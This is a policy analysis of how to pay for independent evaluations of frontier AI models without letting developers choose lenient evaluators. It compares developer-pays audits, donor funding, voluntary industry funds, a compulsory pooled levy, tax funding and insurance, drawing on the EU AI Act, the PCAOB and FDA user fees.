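Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model without waiting for the developer to find an evaluator. It may do so to judge compliance when the information the developer has supplied isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Any outside experts it appoints must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models. The Act doesn't charge developers for these evaluations, so the money must come from the EU's budget.

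This power has serious limits as a substitute for regular audits. The office must have a reason to investigate, and many of the experts it would want already work for developers or have contracts with them. A strict reading of the independence rule might exclude most leading private evaluators.

### Does a licence remove the incentive to please the client?

Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, doubt that licensing is enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had an official designation, but banks could still shop among them for a top rating. Licensed AI verifiers would face the same pressure to give favourable results if developers could choose among them.

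A licence can still help, because it gives the verifier more to lose. For the hypothetical fee-paid evaluator described earlier, honesty cost $1.8 million on average, while leniency carried a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million, an average cost of only $1 million. If exposure also meant removal from a state register, and this doubled the loss to $40 million, leniency would cost $2 million on average, more than honesty.

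That calculation assumes someone might notice the false report. California's agency can investigate alleged violations by registered auditors, but SB 813 doesn't require it to repeat any of an IVO's work, as back-checkers did in Gujarat. If the chance of exposure fell to 2 per cent, even a $40 million loss would deter less than the threat of losing the client. In Illinois, outsiders can read a published, signed report and might spot poor work, though redactions could hide the evidence they would need.

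The bans in Illinois and SB 813 on fees that depend on the result don't affect an auditor's hope that the developer will hire it again. The rules against financial interests cover shareholdings and, in AB 1405, a wider range of business ties. They would exclude some unsuitable firms, but the remaining auditors would still depend on the developer to choose them. Auditors under the EU Code also depend on the developer's choice. Kalkar and colleagues list licensing and frequent audits among the main provisions of the federal proposals but mention no plan for a public body to assign auditors.

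Article 92 is the clearest answer to the objection, because the experts depend on the AI Office for their next appointment and the developer neither picks nor pays them. But it applies only when the office decides to investigate.

From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to pay a proportional share of the cost of administering its act. This levy will fund the officials who receive the audit reports, while each developer makes its own arrangement with its auditor. The state could also use the levy to collect the cost of the audits and choose the auditors itself, much as Kalkar and colleagues propose with their pooled fund for IVOs.

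## Which funding designs would separate payment from control?

A levy separates payment from control only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. The five main designs for paying evaluators differ mostly in who makes that choice.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Incentive that remains | Cost to the public | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays, with conflict rules and rotation | The developer | The developer | To win the next contract from some developer | Supervision only | Developers favour lenient evaluators |
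| Philanthropy | The donor or evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | To please donors and keep access | Tax relief on donations | Donors leave, or the developer refuses access |
| Voluntary industry fund | An independent nonprofit | Developers, by agreement | To keep the largest payers in the fund | Very little | A large payer leaves or threatens to |
| Compulsory pooled levy | An administrator under public supervision | Developers, by law | To please the administrator | Setting up and supervising the system | Lobbying; slow or poor assignments |
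| Government purchase or provision | A public agency | Taxpayers | To save on staff or avoid embarrassing ministers | The whole cost | Budget cuts; political direction |

Evaluators would still need access under all five designs. With a compulsory levy or government funding, legislators could include a right of access in the law that provides the money.

### Repairing developer-pays

Having developers pay for their own audits requires no new fund, and conflict rules can stop an evaluator from owning the developer's shares or selling it advice. Rotation limits how much future work a developer can offer, so if every contract has to end after three years, an evaluator can't earn a fourth year by being lenient.

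But other developers read the evaluator's reports too. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that has to leave one client needs work from the others, and they might not hire it if it has a reputation for severity.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can avoid this problem without a pooled fund. It can order a firm to be reviewed by an independent "skilled person". Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the firm can't choose a lenient one, much like a factory under Gujarat's reformed system.

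An AI regulator could use the same method for a developer it was worried about. It would need the legal power to order a review and enough knowledge to pick a good reviewer. Legislators would also have to decide what justifies an order, because a regulator that waits for signs of trouble may never examine a developer that hides them well.

### Relying on donors

Donors can fund evaluators without a new law. They can also stop at any time, unless they give an endowment, a sum that the evaluator invests to fund its work permanently. At a safe spending rate of 4 per cent a year, an evaluator would need an endowment of $1.5 billion to spend $60 million annually. That endowment would be about 20 times what METR raised in six months of 2026.

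Donors also decide which risks receive attention. A foundation that worries about biological weapons might fund excellent tests for that danger but none for emotional dependence on chatbots. The public would have no say in those priorities, although it would bear some of the cost through tax relief on donations.

### A voluntary industry fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press an AI Assessment Fund modeled on an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the association after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, the kind of inspection body from which TÜV Rheinland later developed.

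Each frontier developer would pay a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. At the time, this would have cost a leading company about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The nonprofit would choose, pay and rotate the assessors, who would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

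Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Developers could do this quickly, since no legislature would have to act. But the fund would have to become much larger, because even the smallest contribution they envisage from a leading company is about twice the amount awarded in the fund's 2025 announcement.

The boiler comparison also has a limit. A factory owner had a strong reason to pay for honest inspections because a faulty boiler could destroy the factory. If an AI model helps a stranger attack a hospital, the developer bears much less of the harm, so it has less reason to want a strict inspector.

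Companies can make a voluntary fund harder to influence by giving up control of the money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. The company initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a contract. But Meta can decline to add more money, and as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board relies wholly on Meta to keep the trust funded.

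Public money could make evaluators less dependent on the AI developers they assess. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed two disputed studies linking fine particles to early deaths. The result was unwelcome to carmakers, but one example can't show how the institute behaves in general.

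### What happens if the largest company leaves?

Suppose five developers share the cost of a $60 million fund in proportion to their revenue:

| Share of revenue | Yearly payment | Payment if the largest company leaves and the others fill the gap | Yearly saving if the fund's budget is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | None | $15 million |
| 30% | $18 million | $36 million | $9 million |
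| 10% | $6 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| 6% | $3.6 million | $7.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 4% | $2.4 million | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |

If the fund is voluntary, the largest company can leave and take half of the income with it. The other four would then have to double their payments to maintain the fund while their biggest competitor paid nothing, and some of them might leave too. Even if the largest company never threatens to leave, the administrator may assign it an agreeable evaluator to avoid that risk. The smallest company has much less influence because its departure would cost the fund only 4 per cent of its income.

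A $60 million reserve would weaken the largest company's threat to stop paying, because the fund could replace that company's payments for two years. Public money would also help. If taxpayers covered half of the budget, the company's share would fall from 50 per cent to 25.

If the levy is compulsory, the largest company must keep paying as long as it does business in the jurisdiction. But it still gains the most from a smaller budget. It could spend several million dollars a year lobbying to halve the fund and come out ahead if it succeeded, while the smallest company would have only $1.2 million a year to gain. The largest company might also lobby over who runs the fund, because a timid administrator could benefit it more than a lower levy.

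Revenue is also an imperfect basis for the charge, because a company that trained a dangerous model before selling anything would pay almost nothing. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees that account for the expected work, including material changes to a model. This would be fairer, but if every material change raised the fee, developers would have a reason to call their changes immaterial.

### How a compulsory levy would work

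In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for a compulsory levy. One body would decide which evaluators are competent. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's fees and budget.

An assignment would have four steps:

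1. Evaluators submit a plan for the work, with a price.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out evaluators that lack the skills, staff or security. It compares prices only among the rest.
3. The developer can object to the committee's choice if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays in stages, for instance when the evaluator delivers its evidence in a form that others can inspect.

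The administrator wouldn't receive the findings, so it couldn't reward evaluators for favorable ones. Evaluators would also earn nothing extra for finding more failures, which would remove one reason to exaggerate them.

Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this work. A regulator could also separate payment from control by billing each developer for its own audit, but it would have more trouble paying for repeat tests that no developer wanted.

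Under this plan, an evaluator would depend on the committee for its next assignment, which is an improvement if the committee rewards accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues want the committee to consider the results of quality reviews, in which the designation body would examine some evaluations at random and others after credible complaints. Without good reviews, the committee might prefer evaluators who never cause trouble, or keep choosing the same ones.

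Many of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. It would also give evaluators a steady income, which benefits its authors' own field. That conflict of interest is a reason to scrutinize the size of the proposed levy, but it doesn't weaken the argument for taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

### The levy that pays for audit inspections

The plan borrows heavily from the fee that funds the PCAOB, the board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Those companies pay most of the fee, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. Companies generally have to contribute if their market value is above $75 million, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. The fee pays for the board's work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore evidence that a levy can support a supervisor, but not of how auditors behave when a levy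 pays them.

The PCAOB also has far more payers than an AI levy would. When the fee was new, more than 8,500 companies were due to receive notices, and the largest 1,000 owed 87 per cent of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Those 1,000 therefore owed less than 0.1 per cent each on average, and few of them had much to gain from fighting the board alone. If an AI levy had five payers, each would have much more to gain from lobbying.

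Politicians have been a greater danger to the PCAOB than any single company. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a bill that would have ended the board's funding and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The provision failed because a Senate official ruled that it didn't qualify for a budget procedure requiring only a simple majority (*Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*, Journal of Accountancy).

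The SEC has to approve the board's budget and fee every year. In January 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and a fee of $306 million, 18.4 per cent less (SEC, 2026). The SEC's chairman said the fee "functions as a tax" on those who pay it. Although the fee comes from companies and brokers, automatic federal spending cuts also withhold $20.6 million of the board's 2026 budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

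Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC (2026) announced four new appointments to the five-member board. The new chairman had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. The SEC then advertised jobs in a new enforcement group for auditing cases. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) inferred that the SEC might take over the board's main role in punishing auditors, though the SEC hadn't announced this.

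The levy gave the board little protection from the government that controlled its budget and appointments. These events don't prove that companies or auditors captured the board. An administration that wanted lighter regulation might have made the same changes without lobbying, and someone with forty years in auditing knows how audits go wrong.

### Did user fees change drug regulators' decisions?

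American drug companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the public agency that decides whether they can sell their products. In 1992 Congress was worried about a backlog of applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, so it let the FDA charge companies fees to speed up its reviews. A company doesn't get its fee back if the FDA rejects the drug, so the payment doesn't directly reward approval.

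The fees came with deadlines. The FDA had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months, later cut to 10, to review a standard one. It was supposed to meet the deadline for nine in ten drugs, and if it didn't, it risked losing fees that paid for its staff.

The fees had the effect Congress intended. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that they paid for more reviewers and brought new drugs to patients sooner. Average approval times fell from 34 months to 16, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Study Suggests That PDUFA's Expedited Process Encourages Approval of Dangerous Drugs*.

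The deadlines also changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped by more than 90 per cent. No such peak existed before the deadlines.

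Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs from the years with deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are rare, so the second figure depends on a small number of drugs.

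Rushed decisions could explain this pattern, particularly if reviewers ran out of time to discuss warnings and labels. Or reviewers may finish simple cases early and leave difficult drugs until the deadline. The study accounted for several differences between drugs but couldn't assign deadlines at random. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged its analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, so the result remains disputed.

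A broader comparison covered 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014) reported that warnings and withdrawals were more common after the fee law. Pharma Manufacturing gave the rate as 26.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent before. However, medicine and safety monitoring also changed over that period, and several earlier studies found no change in the share of new drugs withdrawn.

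The best evidence from the FDA concerns the deadlines attached to company fees. None of the evidence shows that the agency approved drugs to please the companies that paid it. Developers paying an AI levy would also have good reason to ask for quick evaluations, and legislators might consider a guaranteed deadline a fair return for the fee. An evaluator who hadn't finished by the deadline would feel pressure to clear the model. The law could instead let evaluators report that they don't yet have enough evidence, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend treating as a valid finding.

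The fees also affected the rest of the agency. GAO found that a smaller share of the FDA's funds was available for other activities, and that the fee law had contributed to heavier workloads, higher turnover and less training for reviewers. The agency later planned to spend $71 million in fees over five years to monitor drugs already on the market. Legislators could avoid a similar imbalance by reserving part of an AI levy for follow-up tests from the start.

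Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a consumer newsletter, reported that by the 2014 financial year, industry fees covered more than 60 per cent of spending on drug reviews at the FDA's drug centre. Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The FDA is in a weak position in these negotiations because it would lose more than half of its drug review budget if the renewal failed. A permanent levy, with goals that the payers don't negotiate, would reduce this kind of influence.

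### Paying with taxes

If taxpayers fund evaluations, a developer can't threaten to withdraw the money. The stronger objection is that subsidising rich companies is unfair, which also applies to donations. The expense is a weak objection, because a $60 million programme would cost each American less than 20 cents a year. Legislators can also cut the budget in any year, and an agency that buys evaluations has to stop contractors from saving money through careless work.

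Governments could help private evaluators without paying them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends that governments broker relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies. A public broker could negotiate the same access for every qualified evaluator, which would be useful under any of the five designs.

Tax funding seems best suited to tests that use classified information or that a government wants its own staff to run. A levy could pay for regular evaluations of every large developer, so that these evaluations would not have to compete with hospitals and schools for public money each year.

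### Could insurers pay?

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for an AI insurance company, therefore see insurers as natural buyers of audits. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could also charge lower premiums to developers that pass a credible evaluation.

However, an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. If that limit is $500 million, an incident that causes $10 billion of harm costs the insurer no more than one that causes $500 million. The insurer would want to prevent both but would have no financial reason to try harder to prevent the larger one. It would also have little financial reason to prevent harms for which nobody could successfully sue.

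Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are hard to insure because one failure could affect many people around the world, and that governments would first need to establish who is liable. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues describe the evidence on alternatives to having developers pay for audits as limited, and it is too thin to recommend insurers as the main funders. Insurers could still pay for audits of ordinary commercial risks, such as faulty code that damages a customer's business.

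### Objections to assigning evaluators

Of the five designs, only the compulsory levy makes developers pay without letting them choose the evaluator or withdraw the money. This makes it the best design in principle, though it would also be the hardest to run.

The shortage of experts could leave the administrator with no real choice of evaluator, for example if only two organisations can test a model for a particular biological danger and one has a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new evaluators, and let specialists work together under one organisation that is responsible for the result. Because training takes years, legislators could start with a few developers and the most serious risks. Otherwise the administrator might have to approve weak evaluators to meet a legal quota.

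Assignment could also be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If a committee took six weeks to compare bids for each model, it would leave about two weeks for testing before the next release. Longer assignments, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex fields, would avoid this delay. The administrator could then hold a separate competition for unusual work or after an incident.

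Developers may also worry about their trade secrets and model weights if they have to admit an evaluator they didn't choose. This is a good reason to require strict security before an evaluator can bid, and to let developers challenge an assignment when they can point to a specific weakness. An independent arbitrator should then decide, because a developer that could reject evaluators on its own would soon be choosing them again. British financial firms already have to admit reviewers appointed by their regulator, although losing a bank's records is probably less dangerous than losing a frontier model.

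The most difficult objection to a levy is that developers or evaluators could capture its administrator. A developer that now has to win over several evaluators could concentrate on that one administrator. Evaluators could persuade it to require more tests than the risks justify. Excluding both groups from its governing body would help, but many of the people who understand the work have been employed by one or the other.

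Legislators could make capture harder by giving the administrator's leaders fixed terms, setting the levy for several years at a time, and requiring the committee to publish its reasons for each assignment. Publishing the reasons would help outsiders notice if the largest payer kept getting the same lenient evaluator. A small amount of philanthropic or public money should remain outside the fund, so that an evaluator who falls out with the administrator can still afford to publish criticism.
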